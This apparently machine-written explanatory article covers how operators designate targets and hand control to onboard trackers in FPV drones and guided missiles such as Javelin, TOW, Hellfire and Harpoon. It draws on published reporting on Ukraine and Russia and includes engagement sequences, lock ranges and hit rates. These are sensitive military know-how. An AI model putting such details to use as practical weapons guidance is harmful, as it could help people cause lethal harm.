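# Human target designation and lock-on handoff in drones and guided munitions

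## What the operator does and what the weapon does

In many guided weapons, a person, here called the operator, picks a target on a screen or through a sight. Software inside the weapon then follows the target and steers towards it until impact, often with no further contact with the operator. The American Javelin anti-tank missile has worked this way since the 1990s. BAE Systems, which makes guided weapons, dates the first autonomous functions in US munitions to the 1940s.

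Russia's war against Ukraine has spread the design to much cheaper weapons. Both armies now use it on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that a pilot flies through the onboard camera and that often carry explosives. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, estimates 2025 production at around two million FPV drones in Russia and closer to three million in Ukraine. Only some of them carry software that can finish an attack by steering the last part of the flight. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article for a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that pilots still fly most of the way by hand.

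### One attack in eight steps

In each attack, a person or a machine has to find an object, identify it, decide to attack it, designate it, acquire it, track it, steer to it and detonate a charge. One example is an FPV drone attacking a truck, first without and then with a lock-on module, an add-on that lets the drone follow a target by itself.

| Step | Hand-flown FPV drone | Same drone with a lock-on module |
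| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | The crew, often with a second, reconnaissance drone | The crew |
| Identify | The crew, from live video | The crew; some software suggests a label |
| Decide | A commander or the pilot | A commander or the pilot |
| Designate | No separate act: the pilot flies at the truck | The pilot marks the truck on the screen |
| Acquire | The pilot's eye | Software |
| Track | The pilot's eye | Software |
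| Steer | The pilot's hands | Software, sometimes with small corrections from the pilot |
| Detonate | The charge, on reaching the truck | The charge, on reaching the truck |

The upper rows barely differ. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* recounts a strike in the Kharkiv sector that follows them in order. A reconnaissance drone picked up movement at a tree line and zoomed in, and a vehicle appeared on the operator's screen. Heorhii Volkov, the drone unit's commander, ordered a strike. A second drone took off about 20 kilometres from the target. Its radio link was patchy on the approach, but the software stayed locked on the vehicle and the drone dived. Other drones then flew over to confirm the hit.

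"The operator" is a small group of people. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts three to six people involved in hitting one target with one FPV drone, among them a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who makes the decision. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, describes a navigator who talks the pilot towards the target while watching other drones' video. His account is one of the more useful sources on hand-flown attacks because he kept statistics.

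The authority to decide is less settled than it looks in the table. *Doctrine vs Reality*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, argues that where no framework governs targeting, any soldier who can fly an FPV drone is in effect a targeting authority, regardless of rank or legal training. Human control establishes who chose the target, but it doesn't guarantee that the choice was careful, decent or lawful. FPV pilots see their targets in real time, which ought to make it easier to spare civilians. Yet the Institute for the Study of War describes Russian pilots hitting plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry concluded that it amounts to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

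The two columns diverge at the fourth row. A pilot flying by hand designates, acquires and tracks a truck by looking at it and continuing to look. The pilot doesn't have to indicate the target to the drone, because the drone doesn't use that information. Designation becomes a separate step only when a machine has to take over tracking the target.

### Designation, lock and handoff

In designation, the operator marks what the weapon is to attack. This can be very brief. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a demonstration that a Ukrainian manufacturer gave to researchers. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped one switch. A red square then closed around the truck, and the software had control.

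The weapon then relies on a seeker, a tracker and terminal guidance. The seeker is the sensor in the nose that supplies an image or signal; on an FPV drone it is a camera. The tracker is the software that finds the designated object again in each new image. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares it to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years, in which the photographer picks a subject and the camera follows it as it moves. Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last stretch of flight to the target. Ukrainians mostly use "last-mile" navigation or targeting to mean much the same thing. In the truck demonstration, one algorithm tracked the vehicle and another handled the flying.

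Lock is the state in which a tracker is following something in its image and the weapon is steering by it. The older official definition in *JP 1-02* (2008), the U.S. Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms, is close to this. There, "lock on" signifies that a system is "continuously and automatically tracking a target in one or more coordinates", such as range or bearing. The definition doesn't mention the operator or require that the target be the one somebody picked. Unlike designation, which is a person's deliberate act, lock is a condition of the machine, and a tracker can be locked as firmly on the wrong truck as on the right one.

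A drone can appear to have locked onto a target when it hasn't. When videos of supposedly self-guiding Ukrainian FPV drones began to circulate, The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* pointed out that an autopilot holding the drone's last course would explain them equally well. Such a drone doesn't track its target, so it will probably hit a parked tank but miss one that drives off. When a drone does hit, a distant observer can't tell whether it was tracking the target or only holding its course.

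The handoff is when control of the attack passes from the operator to the tracker. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one recorded in a Ukrainian drone's video feed, which Russian forces apparently intercepted. The signal drops out several times early on. At 0:56 the display shows that the drone is waiting for someone to confirm a target. By 1:02 it has locked on, the word "Aim" has changed to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the locked point with no further input.

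Some handoffs leave the operator with partial control. CSIS reports that on one widely used Ukrainian module, the pilot can still nudge the drone's path with the control stick for as long as the link survives. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes an interceptor drone, built to hit other drones, that flies itself at the target once the operator presses a button, but the pilot still controls thrust and can detonate it remotely.

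The boundary between designating and acquiring can blur too. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system had been trained on motorcycles, cars and so on, and that if he sets a point from two or three kilometres out, the system will adjust to the car. This is convenient for the pilot, but it also means that his mark is approximate and the software works out which object it refers to. The machine therefore does a small part of the choosing, or at least of the interpreting, before tracking starts.

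### Why the operator lets go

The main reason in Ukraine is that the radio link tends to fail as the drone nears its target. An FPV drone attacks close to the ground, where hills, buildings and trees come between it and a pilot who may be ten kilometres away. Jajcay describes how pilots work around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia carries it there after the video cuts out. This makes the attack much less precise against a doorway or a window.

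Jamming also disrupts the radio link. Both armies broadcast noise on the frequencies that drones use, and some vehicles carry their own jammers, so interference can get stronger as the drone approaches its target. Enemy electronic warfare brought down the drone in 31 percent of the sorties that Jajcay recorded. Unannounced jamming by the team's own side accounted for about another three percent, and interference from other drones for at least three percent more. Together, these caused more than a third of the sorties to fail, not counting any in which terrain cut the link. The figures come from one team in a sector with heavy fighting in 2024 and 2025, and Jajcay says that commanders sometimes insisted on flying into jamming they knew about.

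An onboard tracker can follow a target without a link to the operator. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision in these drones as the ability to memorise an image of a target and lock onto it even if it moves, and traces Ukraine's interest to drones losing their signal before reaching their targets. Savage's *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, cites Oleksandr Bornyakov, then a Ukrainian deputy minister, who told reporters in June 2024 that operators typically select the target 500 to 1,000 metres out, roughly the range at which Russian tactical jammers work. Lock-on helps only over this last stretch, because the module has nothing to follow if the link fails before the pilot designates a target.

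Steering by hand is also hard. FPV drones descend from racing drones, which favour agility over stability, and Jajcay saw experienced pilots fly into trees and power lines. Signal delay makes moving targets harder to hit. Ukrainian operators told CSIS of lags of two to three seconds. A truck at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so a pilot with such a lag is aiming at a place the truck has left. BAE Systems says more generally that people cannot decide and communicate within the few seconds available on final approach. BAE sells products in this field, but the drone pilots' experience supports its claim.

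Infantry have an older reason, largely unrelated to radio, for letting a missile guide itself. A soldier who guides an anti-tank missile by keeping a sight on the target has to stay in place, in view of the enemy, until the missile lands. With a missile that guides itself, which soldiers call "fire and forget", the gunner can take cover or move as soon as it has left the tube.

The published figures give only a rough idea of how much the handoff improves the odds of a hit. Operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, rising to 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots; the same study gives 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation. Jajcay's team, flying by hand, hit its intended target on 43 percent of sorties, but on only 20 to 30 percent when the missions it had to decline are included. The baseline can therefore roughly halve depending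 on what counts as an attempt. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes one of the modules, told the Kyiv Independent that a brigade using it had gone from 20 to 80 percent, which he called a preliminary result. Nobody in these accounts compared manual flying with the handoff on the same targets under the same jamming. The gain is probably large, since pilots at the front report it as well as vendors, but its exact size is less certain. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), Mex said of a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank that without the extra guidance "we simply could not hit it".

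### Hand-steered weapons and weapons that search

Two other designs leave more or less of the work to the operator than this one. In a hand-steered weapon, the operator tracks the target and steers until impact, and can turn the weapon away at the last moment if the link still holds. Ordinary FPV drones work this way, as do fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a trailing cable that cannot be jammed. Cable is the main alternative to lock-on as a solution to jamming. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones the Guard uses.

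A weapon that searches for its own targets also performs the steps at the top of the table. Its operator chooses an area or a type of target, and the weapon finds the particular object and attacks it. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is the standard example in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The newer Russian V2U drone can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved, but the extent of its autonomy is disputed. CSIS calls it the closest anyone has come to full autonomy on board a drone and says that no one has fielded a fully autonomous system, though the same paper later describes Russia as fielding them.

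US policy is based on the same difference and calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with a lock-on module seems to fit this definition clearly, because a person found the truck, judged it to be military and marked it. A human also made the decision to strike, as Ukraine has said is required.

The operator made that decision about an object seen on a screen, perhaps a kilometre away, but the charge goes off at whatever the tracker is following when the drone arrives. In the seconds between lock and impact, the attack rests on a decision already made, and things can go wrong. Combat footage from January 2024, which the Institute for the Study of War cites among reported glitches in the weapon's lock-on mode, shows a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then divert at the last minute towards something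 no one had selected.

For the result to remain the operator's choice, the tracker must, at a minimum, have locked onto the object the operator meant and still be following it when the weapon arrives. The object must also be what the operator took it for, and remain so until impact; a truck can stop beside a bus, or its crew can climb out with their hands up. If any of these conditions fails, it matters whether someone can notice in time to act.

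## How anti-tank missiles came to guide themselves

Gunners steered early anti-tank missiles by hand throughout the flight, so they could correct a mistake until almost the last second. Over roughly thirty years, designers moved the gunner's tasks to the launcher and then to the missile itself. Most of these changes made it easier to hit the target and still let gunners change their minds after firing, but they lost that ability when designers moved the target tracker into the missile.

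### From joystick to seeker

The Soviet Malyutka, better known by its NATO name Sagger, entered service in 1963 and could reach 3,000 metres. The gunner steered it with a small joystick, which sent commands down a thin wire that unspooled behind the missile. The gunner had to watch the missile and the target at once and try to bring one onto the other, for about 25 seconds at full range. Gunners could switch to a different tank halfway or fly the missile into the ground. They needed a lot of practice and steady nerves, and tank crews learned to shoot at where a missile had come from, hoping to make the gunner flinch.

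Semi-automatic command guidance automated the harder half of this job, steering the missile. The American TOW missile has worked this way since 1970, with a range of 3,000 metres at first and 3,750 later. A sensor on the launcher tracks a beacon on the missile's tail and measures how far the missile has strayed from the gunner's line of sight, and the launcher sends corrections by wire. *Antitank Weapons* (1987), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the gunner's remaining task with TOW and the lighter Dragon missile as keeping the crosshairs on the target.

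The sensor on a TOW launcher tracks the missile, and only the gunner tracks the tank. Designation therefore lasts for the whole flight, because the target is whatever the crosshairs are on. Moving the sight to another vehicle sends the missile there, and the missile will probably miss if the gunner ducks.

Laser beam riding needs no wire. The launcher projects a laser beam along the line of sight, a detector in the missile's tail senses the missile's position in the beam, and the missile steers back towards the middle. Ukraine's Stugna-P, in service since 2011, uses this method out to about 5,000 metres. The gunner's task is much the same as with TOW, but the Stugna-P also has a remote control panel, so the gunner can steer from tens of metres away from the launcher, which gives some protection from return fire.

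In laser designation, someone points a laser at the target, and a seeker in the missile's nose homes in on the reflected light. The American Hellfire, which the US Army fielded in the mid-1980s, can hit a tank about eight kilometres away. Someone other than the shooter can hold the laser, such as a scout on the ground or the crew of a second helicopter, while the launching crew turns away. Whoever holds the laser has to keep the spot on the target until impact, but can still divert the missile by moving the spot onto something else or onto empty ground.

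The Javelin, which reached its first US Army unit in 1996, is the standard example of a fire-and-forget missile with an imaging seeker. The gunner marks the target in the seeker's image before firing.

| Guidance | Example | In service from | Range | Operator's task during flight | What the operator can still change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual steering by wire | Malyutka (Sagger) | 1963 | 3,000 m | Watch missile and target, steer | Target, or abandon the attack |
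| Semi-automatic command | TOW | 1970 | 3,000 m, later 3,750 m | Hold the sight on the target | Target, or abandon the attack |
| Laser beam riding | Stugna-P | 2011 | About 5,000 m | Hold the sight on the target | Target, or abandon the attack |
| Laser designation | Hellfire | Mid-1980s | About 8,000 m | Hold a laser spot on the target | Target, within the seeker's view, or abandon the attack |
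| Fire-and-forget imaging | Javelin | 1996 | 2,000 m, later 2,500 m | None | Nothing |

The modes did not replace one another in order. The Stugna-P is 15 years newer than the Javelin, and armies still use TOW.

The US infantry wanted the kind of missile in the last row of the table because its portable missile in the 1980s, the Dragon, reached only about 1,000 metres, was inaccurate, and required the gunner to stay exposed for up to 11 seconds while holding the sight on a tank. In 1981 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began work on a fire-and-forget missile that would reach 2,000 metres, weigh under 35 pounds (16 kilograms) and strike tanks from above, where their armour is thinnest. Five years later the Army paid three companies $30 million each to prove rival designs for a Dragon replacement. Ford Aerospace offered a laser beam rider, Hughes a missile on a fibre-optic cable, and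 Texas Instruments a missile with an imaging infrared seeker. The beam rider would have kept the gunner involved during flight, as a fibre-optic missile can, but the Army and Marine Corps chose the imaging seeker.

Some missiles already homed on heat. The U.S. Army's *Forward Looking Infrared*, a draft appendix for Javelin gunners, distinguishes the Javelin from heat seekers such as the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, which form no image of the target. A heat seeker can pick out an aircraft because it is hot against a fairly empty sky, but a tank sits among sun-warmed rocks, other vehicles and sometimes burning wrecks, so a missile needs an image that shows the tank's shape.

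Putting a thermal camera in the missile is expensive because each Javelin destroys the cooled camera in its nose, while a TOW crew keeps its sight and tracking electronics for the next shot. A single Javelin round cost about $78,000 in 2002.

### A Javelin shot from sight to impact

The weapon has two parts. The command launch unit is a reusable box with sights, a screen and triggers, and the round is a missile in a disposable tube. The U.S. Army's *Javelin* (2013), the manual for gunners and their leaders, covers the whole sequence.

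Other people have usually narrowed the choice of target before the gunner sees one. A leader assigns each gunner a sector and may describe a particular vehicle by its distance from a landmark. The commander ranks types of vehicle by priority. The gunner then searches the sector through the launch unit, which has a daylight sight and a thermal sight. The thermal sight has a wide view for searching and a narrower one, magnified nine times, for a closer look. The Block 1 upgrade raised the narrower view's magnification to twelve times.

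The Army divides finding a target into four steps: the gunner detects something, classifies it as wheeled or tracked, recognises it as a tank or a personnel carrier, and identifies it as enemy or friendly. After the third step a gunner may already know enough to fire, according to the manual, but still has to identify the target because allies and enemies can own the same vehicles. All four steps rely on the launch unit's picture. With the original version's sight, the gunner cannot tell targets apart beyond 2,000 metres, which is also the missile's maximum effective range.

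The gunner next activates the missile by squeezing a trigger on the left handgrip. A single-use unit containing a battery and compressed argon powers the missile's electronics and cools the seeker, whose infrared detector works only when very cold. Cooling takes about ten seconds. The unit lasts about four minutes, which limits how long the gunner has to decide whether to fire.

Once the seeker is cold, the screen can show the missile's own image. This image covers one degree of the scene, an area about 35 metres wide at a distance of 2,000 metres, and is deliberately less detailed than the launch unit's. The gunner uses the launch unit's sharper image to tell friend from foe, so the seeker's image needs only enough detail to follow the chosen vehicle. The U.S. Army accepts the loss of detail because the gunner already knows what the target is by this stage.

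This reasoning holds only if the vehicle in the second picture is the one the gunner identified in the first. Marks on the launch unit's display show the gunner which part of the scene will appear in the second picture. The switch presumably takes more care when the target is in a column of similar vehicles than when it is a single tank in an open field. The gunner can switch back to the first, sharper picture to check.

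The gunner also chooses whether the missile attacks from above or directly. By default it climbs to about 160 metres on a 2,000-metre shot and comes down on the vehicle's roof. In direct attack it stays lower, peaking at about 60 metres, and hits the side. Direct attack is for targets under cover, where a missile from above would hit the cover first. The gunner must choose before lock-on, and the missile's software works out the exact path.

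To lock on while the missile is still in the tube, the gunner fits the track gates, a frame on the display, around the target and squeezes the left trigger again. If the lock is poor, the gunner can break it and try again. A separate trigger on the right handgrip fires the missile. *FGM-148 Javelin*, a reference page on the GlobalSecurity website, instead describes a single trigger pull that locks on and launches the missile. The Army's two-trigger account is the better one to follow. The difference matters because a gunner whose missile locked and launched in one action could not check what it had locked onto before it launched.

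At launch, a small motor pushes the missile out of the tube, and the main motor lights about 15 feet (5 metres) away. The missile's guidance unit keeps the seeker pointed at the target and sends steering signals to the fins. The gunner can reload and fire up to three missiles in two minutes.

The missile takes about 4.6 seconds to fly 1,000 metres and 14.5 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, according to one published table, so the second kilometre takes about twice as long as the first. This fits the Army's safety instructions, in which the main motor has burned out by 850 metres and the missile coasts the rest of the way. Elsewhere, the manual gives a speed of about 1,000 metres per seven seconds, which is a reasonable average for a long shot but too slow for a short one.

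A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres during the shorter flight and 145 metres during the longer one. The tracker is designed to follow such movement, but a building can block its view. The U.S. Army therefore tells gunners to consider, before they fire, how fast the target is moving, what cover it might reach before impact and what stands in the missile's path. In towns, the Army expects a vehicle crossing a street to be visible for only 10 to 15 seconds, which may be too short to lock on. A TOW gunner has to make similar predictions but can revise them while the missile flies.

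The slowest part of the sequence is getting the thermal sight ready, which takes two and a half to three and a half minutes. For emergencies, the Army teaches a faster version without the thermal sight. The gunner then has only the 4x daylight sight and the seeker's small picture. The missile tracks just as well, but the gunner loses the best sight for telling whose vehicle it is.

### Lock-on before launch and after launch

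The Javelin is a lock-on-before-launch weapon, so it acquires its target while the operator can still withhold fire. A lock-on-after-launch weapon acquires its target only in flight.

Locking on before launch lets the gunner check that the object inside the frame is the vehicle they meant to hit. It also reveals some failures before the missile leaves the tube. For example, the seeker may be unable to separate a tank from the ground behind it if the two are at nearly the same temperature. The main drawback is that gunner and missile both need a clear view of the target. The gunner has to come partly out of cover to get one, and cannot attack anything the seeker is unable to pick out from the launch point.

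Locking after launch removes this restriction, and in the Hellfire it doesn't change who picks the target. The Hellfire's seeker can find the laser spot before the missile leaves the helicopter, or the crew can fire from behind a hill and let the seeker find the spot in flight. In the second case, the crew can't see the lock before firing, but the seeker is looking for laser pulses with a code set in advance, and a person is pointing that laser at a particular tank.

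The Harpoon anti-ship missile, in US service since 1977, has no such mark to look for. Its crew can send it to where a ship should be, and when it arrives it switches on its radar and homes in on a ship it detects there. If the intended ship is the only one around, the result is the same as if someone had locked the missile onto it beforehand, but if a freighter has sailed into the area, the missile may hit the freighter instead. The crew chooses a place and time, believing the intended ship will be there. Which ship the missile homes in on then depends on what is in the area its seeker can search when it switches on, which US policy calls the acquisition basket.

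The moment of lock-on is therefore a slightly misleading guide to how much a person has chosen. It is more useful to ask whether someone marked the particular object, or saw the lock in time to refuse it. A Javelin gunner does both. With a laser-guided Hellfire, someone marks the object even when the missile locks on in flight. When a Harpoon is sent to an estimated position, no one does either. An FPV drone with a lock-on module is strictly a lock-on-after-launch weapon, since it may have been in the air for many minutes before it locks on. But its pilot marks the target in live video and can decline to attack for as long as the link holds, so in how its target is chosen it is closer to the Javelin than to the Harpoon.

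### The evidence on hits and survival

The argument for fire-and-forget missiles is that they hit more often and that more of their gunners survive. Both claims are plausible, but the public evidence for them is weaker than one might expect for weapons this old.

In 1987 GAO tried to assess the infantry's anti-tank weapons on five measures, including the chance of a hit, the chance of a kill and the survival of the gunner, and to determine how far weather, enemy countermeasures and human factors such as stress would reduce them. The key performance figures for TOW are deleted from the public version. GAO reported that combat conditions can severely reduce effectiveness, and that tests of different weapons had not varied the same conditions in the same way, which limits comparison between them. The Army's simulations of a war in Europe are of little use for judging any one missile, because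 the share of Soviet armour that infantry anti-tank weapons disabled in the close battle ranged from 18 to 89 percent, depending on the terrain, the mix of weapons and other factors.

One Army field test examined whether gunners using TOW, Dragon and Shillelagh (a missile fired from a tank's gun) could keep tracking vehicles that were manoeuvring to throw them off. The Javelin later took over this tracking from the gunner. A trial like this measures the gunner's part in semi-automatic guidance more directly than a count of destroyed tanks would, because a miss can also come from a faulty missile and a hit doesn't always destroy the tank.

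The evidence gap is larger for gunner survival. In its 1987 review, GAO found no information for comparing losses between weapons under the same test conditions, and none on how combat stress would slow a gunner's rate of fire. Because Congress required it, the Army later tested two possible stopgaps side by side, an improved Dragon and the Swedish BILL missile. GAO's *Infantry Antitank Weapons Tests* accepted the tests of tank-killing power as reasonable but concluded that the Army had not adequately compared gunner survivability, either in these tests or earlier. Even a good comparison would not have settled the value of fire-and-forget, because both missiles required the gunner to keep aiming until impact.

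US forces fired more than 1,000 Javelins in the 2003 Iraq war, and the weapon came out of it with a good reputation, but the number fired doesn't show how many hit. *An Ode to the Sagger Drill*, a paper from the Association of the United States Army, opens with a video, posted by a Ukrainian special forces unit in February 2023, of Stugna-P missiles striking a Russian armoured column. The footage shows that a missile with a gunner in control can still destroy modern armour, but not how often, because units choose which videos to post and have little reason to include the misses.

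Without good data, the argument that gunners survive more often rests mostly on distance and time. The U.S. Army puts the maximum effective range of most machine guns at about 1,000 metres, so a Dragon gunner had to stay still within their range for the missile's whole flight. A Javelin gunner is very probably safer, because he can fire from twice as far away and leave at once, and the launch is harder to spot. But the range and the launch improved along with the guidance, so it is hard to tell how much of the added safety comes from not having to guide the missile after launch. The Stugna-P's remote panel also suggests that an army can protect gunners in other ways.

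A Javelin gunner cannot correct a mistake after launch, which makes identifying the target beforehand more important. US troops had killed some of their own side in the 1991 Gulf War. GAO's *Javelin Antitank Weapon* (1992) examined whether the Army required the new missile to be better at distinguishing friend from foe, and called for a reassessment of its identification capability. The later Block 1 upgrade gave the launch unit a more magnified view, which helps gunners identify targets before they fire.

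Losing the ability to correct the missile in flight matters much more at longer range. At 1,000 metres the missile arrives in under five seconds, so a gunner who could still steer it would barely have time to notice an error and respond. At 2,000 metres the flight takes more than 14 seconds, which is enough for a TOW gunner to recognise a friendly vehicle and steer the missile away, but a Javelin gunner has no way to redirect the missile after launch.

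## Terminal guidance on first-person-view drones

The pilot of an FPV drone with a lock-on module flies most of the way by hand and finds the target through the drone's camera. The module then takes over for the last few hundred metres, or for as much as two kilometres on some versions. A Javelin gunner, by contrast, gives up control of the missile at launch. But because drones are slow, the time between the pilot's decision and impact can still be longer than it is for a Javelin.

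### The attack from the pilot's side

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack in Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses, and Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary attack drones. A Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, then tried a Bumblebee, an American-designed quadcopter that can finish an attack by itself. From high above the village, he pointed one of its cameras at the eastern side of a building. His navigator, Bober, checked the picture, then a digital map, and confirmed the location. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived. It lost contact with both men during the dive but continued and exploded against an outside wall, while another drone filmed the impact.

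Lipa and Bober chose the building much as a crew flying by hand would have, and they finished choosing before Lipa touched the switch.

The same newspaper reported on a test of Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The test pilot, Janusz, moved a square white cursor over a moving SUV, and a small window opened with a stabilised close-up. He then selected "pixel lock", NORDA's name for the handoff. The word "ENGAGE" appeared and he took his hands off the controller. The drone dived from about 65 metres up and had almost reached the windscreen when Janusz took back control and turned it away. He repeated this for half an hour, and the driver never managed to evade the drone. The test conditions were easy, with daylight, slow speeds, a clear view and no other traffic for the tracker to confuse with the SUV.

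At one point Janusz swung the drone round and the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in. The software briefly gave him the option to lock onto that too. It would apparently have followed whatever he marked, so only his judgment distinguished a target from his own van.

The sequence is similar on TFL-1, a module made by the Kyiv company The Fourth Law. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in which the pilot selects an old car that an employee is driving along a dirt road, sees a red flash confirming the lock, and lets go of the control stick.

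Some modules have a cruise mode that starts when the drone meets jamming, before the pilot has marked a target. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, has a display that warns the pilot of interference and a setting that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming, according to CSIS. TFL-1 has a similar mode. The drone isn't tracking anything during this time, and the pilot needs the video feed back to designate a target.

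### How far out the module takes over

Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded The Fourth Law in 2023. The company's terminal guidance module, TFL-1, is the first of five planned stages, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025); in the third, drones would detect and engage targets themselves. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* says that TFL-1 flies the final 400 to 500 metres and uses coloured modes to show the pilot who or what is in control. In July 2026 the company and the drone maker TAF released the Kolibri 10 Advance, a strike drone with the module built in. DroneXL reports that its operator can designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. In October 2026 NPR still reported a distance of 500 metres for The Fourth Law's own drone,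 so the longer distance is probably a maximum rather than the usual range.

TAF also has its own module, Last Mile. According to Militarnyi's *Mass Production of Last Mile Drone Homing Modules Will Be Launched*, it can lock onto a stationary object from 500 metres but a moving one from only 150. Most advertised ranges don't distinguish between the two.

All the distances below come from manufacturers or industry sources. The times are simple estimates that assume a stationary target and a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour, the top speed published for The Fourth Law's own drone. They would be shorter in a faster dive and longer if the target were driving away.

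| Module | Distance at lock | Time from lock to impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last Mile, moving target | 150 m | 7 seconds |
| Early Russian FPV module | 200 m | 9 seconds |
| Last Mile, stationary target | 500 m | 23 seconds |
| TFL-1, 2025 | 400–500 m | 18–23 seconds |
| TFL-1 on Kolibri 10 Advance, 2026 | Up to 1,000 m | Up to 45 seconds |
| Underdog, first versions | 400 m | 18 seconds |
| Underdog, summer 2025 | 2,000 m | 90 seconds |

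A Javelin covers 2,000 metres in 14.5 seconds. A drone that locks on from half that distance could take about 45 seconds to reach its target, and a lot can change around a truck in that time. The pilot can sometimes use this time to call off the attack. Janusz twice turned his drone away when it had almost reached the target, and TAF advertises that an operator can abort a Last Mile attack. But the pilot can abort only while the link holds, and pilots use these modules mainly because they expect to lose it.

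At longer range, the pilot and the tracker also have a smaller image of the target to work with. One Ukrainian manufacturer told the Institute for the Study of War in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. CSIS, by contrast, gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and two in ideal conditions. Cameras and software differ, so both accounts may be right about the products they describe. The longest ranges given by makers are still best read as what a module can do in favourable conditions.

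### Bumblebee, Switchblade and the Russian versions

The Bumblebee is made by Perennial Autonomy, a venture founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and previously known by several names, including Swift Beat and Project Eagle. According to a source close to the company cited in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026), the software identifies possible targets and the human operator chooses among them. It therefore helps find targets as well as follow them, whereas TFL-1 in its basic form leaves finding them to the pilot. The source added that the company deliberately stopped short of full autonomy.

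The American Switchblade 600, which AeroVironment introduced in 2020, is a complete weapon rather than a module for other drones. Operator and munition divide the work nearly as they do on cheap FPV drones. A soldier launches it from a tube, watches its video on a tablet and marks a target, which the munition then tracks and attacks. The operator can call off the attack and try again while the link lasts. The Switchblade 600 has an anti-tank warhead and a range of more than 40 kilometres, and costs many times as much as an FPV drone.

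Russia probably had terminal guidance on drones slightly earlier than Ukraine. Its Lancet-3 attack drone had machine vision by late 2023, and on 6 January 2024 the Ukrainian analyst Serhii Flesh reported intercepting video from a Russian FPV drone that could acquire targets automatically. A Russian industry source later told the state news agency TASS that Russian manufacturers had added target-locking to ordinary radio-controlled FPV drones. According to Defense Mirror's *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare*, which relays the TASS report, the operator locks onto a vehicle or building and the drone continues alone if the video fails. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that divides the work between operator and drone in the same way.

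Many Russian drone designs start with volunteers and civilian engineers, and the state then finances and mass-produces those that have worked in combat, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Lock-on has since moved to larger aircraft. bne IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* describes a version of the long-range Geran drone that lets its operator lock onto a target such as a locomotive from about a kilometre away. By July 2026 Russia had put the same equipment on the Gerbera, a $10,000 drone originally built as a decoy for more valuable ones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026). The following month, the chief executive of the state-owned manufacturer Kalashnikov said another weapon with an AI-supported seeker, the Kub-10ME, would "soon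 appear on the frontline" (Janes, 2026).

### From crowdfunding to mass procurement

Ukraine's first widely shared combat videos of the technology date from March 2024. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, published footage from the 60th and 63rd Mechanized Brigades in which a drone locks onto its target and hits it even after jamming cuts the link to its operator. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* reports that he launched an appeal for 50 million hryvnias, about $1.2 million, to buy more than 1,300 of the drones at roughly $900 each. Sternenko expected the government to start buying them once the technology was mature.

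AI terminal guidance took longer to reach wide use on first-person-view drones than videos of it suggested. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In the summer of 2024, the head of one Ukrainian drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms for the slow progress. Another manufacturer still called the technology "raw" in May 2025, after almost two years of testing. The Ukrainian and Russian armies had put much of their effort into fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

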